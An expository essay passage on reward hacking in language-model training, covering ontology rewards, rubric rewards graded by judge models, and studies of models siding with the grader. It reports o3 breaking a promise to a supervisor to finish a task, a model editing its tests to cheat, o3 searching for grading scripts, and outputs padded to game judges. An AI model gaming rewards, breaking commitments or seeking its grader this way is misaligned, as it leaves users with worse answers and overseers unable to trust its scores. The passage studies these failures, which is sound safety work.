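The three formulas reward knowledge of recorded facts, which is meant to improve the model's reasoning, but none of them checks whether its yes-or-no answer is right. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* describes these rewards as ensuring that the model's outputs agree with established biology, but the formulas can't ensure this. The keyword reward, for example, divides the number of matching keywords by the number recorded. A model could get the full reward by listing hundreds of common keywords, as long as they included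 all the recorded ones.

The main comparisons used the likelihood reward, where that trick would not work. Istrate and colleagues trained models on the Gene Ontology alone, on experimental results alone, on one followed by the other, and on a random mixture of the two. They repeated this with a small neural network's predictions in place of the experimental results. They then tested the models on questions that experiments had already answered, so a model that had only learned to repeat annotations would have done badly.

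Training on the Gene Ontology alone helped the model find more real effects, but made it worse at recognising when there was no effect. Training on the Gene Ontology first and experimental results second worked better than the reverse. Istrate and colleagues conclude that this kind of knowledge is most useful early, and that adding it late can dilute what the model has learned from experiments.

The paper shows the Gene Ontology results in charts, but its detailed table covers only models trained without the Gene Ontology. The table reports balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rates on real effects and on non-effects. The model trained on experimental results scored 0.883, the model trained on the network's predictions scored 0.855, and the untrained model scored 0.522, where guessing would give 0.5. Training clearly helped, but how much the Gene Ontology contributed is much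 less clear.

*Reasoning with cells*, Biohub's account of its rBio model, acknowledges that soft rewards risk producing an inaccurate model. As a safeguard, Biohub compared rBio with several ordinary language models, and rBio outperformed them. This is a reasonable test of overall accuracy, but it can't show which errors rBio learned from its reward.

### When a missing fact costs points

A reward based on annotations doesn't follow the open-world reading, because it can penalise a model for stating a true fact that nobody has recorded. Suppose that the Gene Ontology describes a gene in eight words, and a model repeats them and adds eight more about a second function, which is real but unrecorded. The text-overlap reward combines two shares: how much of the record the model reproduced (all of it) and how much of the model's statement is in the record (half). In its simplest version, which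 compares single words, the score is:

2 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67

The model would have scored 1 without the true addition. The keyword reward would give the addition no credit but wouldn't penalise it. The likelihood reward makes the recorded wording more probable, which leaves less probability for everything else.

Such gaps are common. Only 47% of human protein-coding genes have a reviewed annotation in all three branches of the Gene Ontology, according to *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*. The gaps are concentrated in little-studied genes. A model could learn that these genes do very little, and a test made up mostly of well-studied genes might not reveal the error.

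Researchers could measure the effect directly by deleting a random tenth of the annotations, retraining, and comparing the results. Deleting annotations only from little-studied genes would make the test more realistic.

### Rubrics as rewards

Rubrics are a much more common training target than ontologies, because developers can write one for almost any task. A judge model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the points become the reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of the resulting improvement was real. They trained a model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong judge. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and had three stronger models check the same answers against them. They counted the judge's decision as wrong only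 if all three models found that the answer did not meet the criterion.

With the weak judge, the share of new credits that were false rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Larger trained models, with up to 32 billion parameters, behaved no better under the weak judge.

The judges made three kinds of mistakes, in similar numbers. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited claims the answer never made, or accepted content that was only roughly on topic. For example, a criterion might require a reply to say that a baby's fever can mean a serious infection and that a doctor must see the baby today. A judge that passed a reply with only the first statement would teach the model to leave out the urgent one.

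Better judges can reduce such mistakes, but they can't supply criteria that nobody wrote. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong judge and compared its answers with those of the untrained model. When the three stronger models used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. When they judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers on a scale from 1 to 7:

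| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. The model learned to write long answers that covered everything but got more of it wrong. Any quality that the specification omits can get worse without lowering the score, just as BEHAVIOR-1K's robot could leave the iron on.

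These results come from only one run of each setup, and the final judges were also language models, which may miss some of the same flaws as the training judge. But *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a model tested on HealthBench's hardest questions throughout its training. A stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 20 points from its peak. By then, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one ran to the maximum length.

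### Siding with the grader

A model may also learn a more general strategy than exploiting one criterion. It may work out what its grader rewards and do that, whatever the user asked for. This is hard to detect because the grader usually rewards what the user asked for. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained copies of the model on thousands of invented documents. In one version, the documents said that OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other version swapped what the grader rewarded and what the leadership wanted.

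They did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from a single training run that included no safety training. Each then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish a programming task. This is how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
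| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken its promise at a similar rate, near 87%, before it saw any documents. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep the promise, even though the same documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the task finished. A similar gap appeared in a second test, about falsifying reports.

The researchers also used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, o3 increasingly sided with the grader when the grader's preference conflicted with that of users or OpenAI's leadership. Its choices between users and leadership changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear on short programming problems and the promise test, but weaker and less certain on two other sets of tasks.

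Højmark and colleagues caution that this was one training run, tested mostly on short programming tasks, and that the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. But they found the same tendency in a different model, gpt-oss-120b, after another group's training had taught it to cheat by editing its tests. Its average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. None of the documents mentioned editing tests. A faulty target may therefore teach a model to put the score first in general, and correcting the target later might not undo this.

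### Repairing the criteria

The most obvious response is to revise the criteria as people find exploits, much as curators revise terms. Earlier researchers saw models add praise of their own work to fool the judge, and responded with criteria against it. Mahmoud and colleagues, who cite this work, suggest adding more such criteria or updating rubrics during training, but they tested neither. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing a rubric's defects before training starts, on the grounds that other methods leave them in place.

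The case for repair is sound, since the strong judge could not make up for what the rubrics left out. But partial repair helps less than one might expect. Suppose that the 1% of false successes come from five separate faults of equal size. After four repairs, a set of 200 outputs still contains a false success with probability:

1 − 0.998²⁰⁰ ≈ 33%

Software can check only part of a repair. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reorganises rubrics into groups of criteria and uses automatic checks to confirm that each criterion appears exactly once and that every weight is positive. These checks don't test whether the descriptions are factually correct, and neither do the scripts that check each SNOMED CT release.

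Slow correction is another difficulty. A request to change SNOMED CT can take more than eight months to reach a release, while training rBio on a single source of reward took about ten days. Anyone who corrected a training target at the curators' usual pace would finish long after the model had learned the error.

### Keeping some criteria out of training

Developers can also grade a model with criteria that it never trains on. In the closest experiment, Yang and colleagues hid a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. The selection changed each time, so the model could not rely on any single criterion, but no criterion stayed hidden permanently.

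Hiding part of the rubric slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria hidden. On the medical questions, hiding criteria raised the average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1%. Hiding 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than hiding none, perhaps because too little of the rubric was left. Hiding similar criteria together worked better, because otherwise a near-copy of a hidden criterion could keep rewarding the same trick.

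The evidence is better for using a separate measure to decide when to stop. In the medical run, the stronger judge's score gave a reason to stop at step 240, while the training judge's score was still rising. But the separate measure must differ in more than wording, because withheld criteria that also reward only completeness will miss the same loss of accuracy. If developers use the withheld criteria to choose among hundreds of versions of a model, the selection problem returns.

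Withheld criteria also have to be stored where the model can't access them. Højmark and colleagues report that versions of o3 looked for the grader in up to a third of attempts on some tests, for example by opening a grading script.

### Using the ontology as a check

The last reply is to keep the ontology out of the reward and use it to examine finished work. *New publication uses ontology reasoning to evaluate genome-scale function annotations* (2026), from the Saudi university KAUST, describes a project that used the Gene Ontology and additional logical constraints to check whether all the functions predicted for an organism could plausibly exist together. Researchers usually assess predicted functions one protein at a time. A check of the whole set could reveal a gap if, for example, the predictions included the first and third steps of an essential pathway but no protein for the second.

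The Gene Ontology Consortium is similarly cautious. It works with the organisers of a regular competition for function-prediction programs but does not add the programs' predictions to its knowledgebase, because they are not yet precise enough. This protects users from the programs' errors and prevents a program from later training on its own mistakes as if they were reviewed facts.

A check becomes unreliable once a system optimises against it. Suppose a validation program wrongly accepts 1% of bad terms, and an agent produces only bad terms. A single attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of passing, but if the agent can keep trying, it has an 87% chance of getting a bad term accepted within 200 attempts, even if nobody has trained it on the check. Curators could limit the number of attempts, or record how many preceded each accepted term and first review the terms that took the most.
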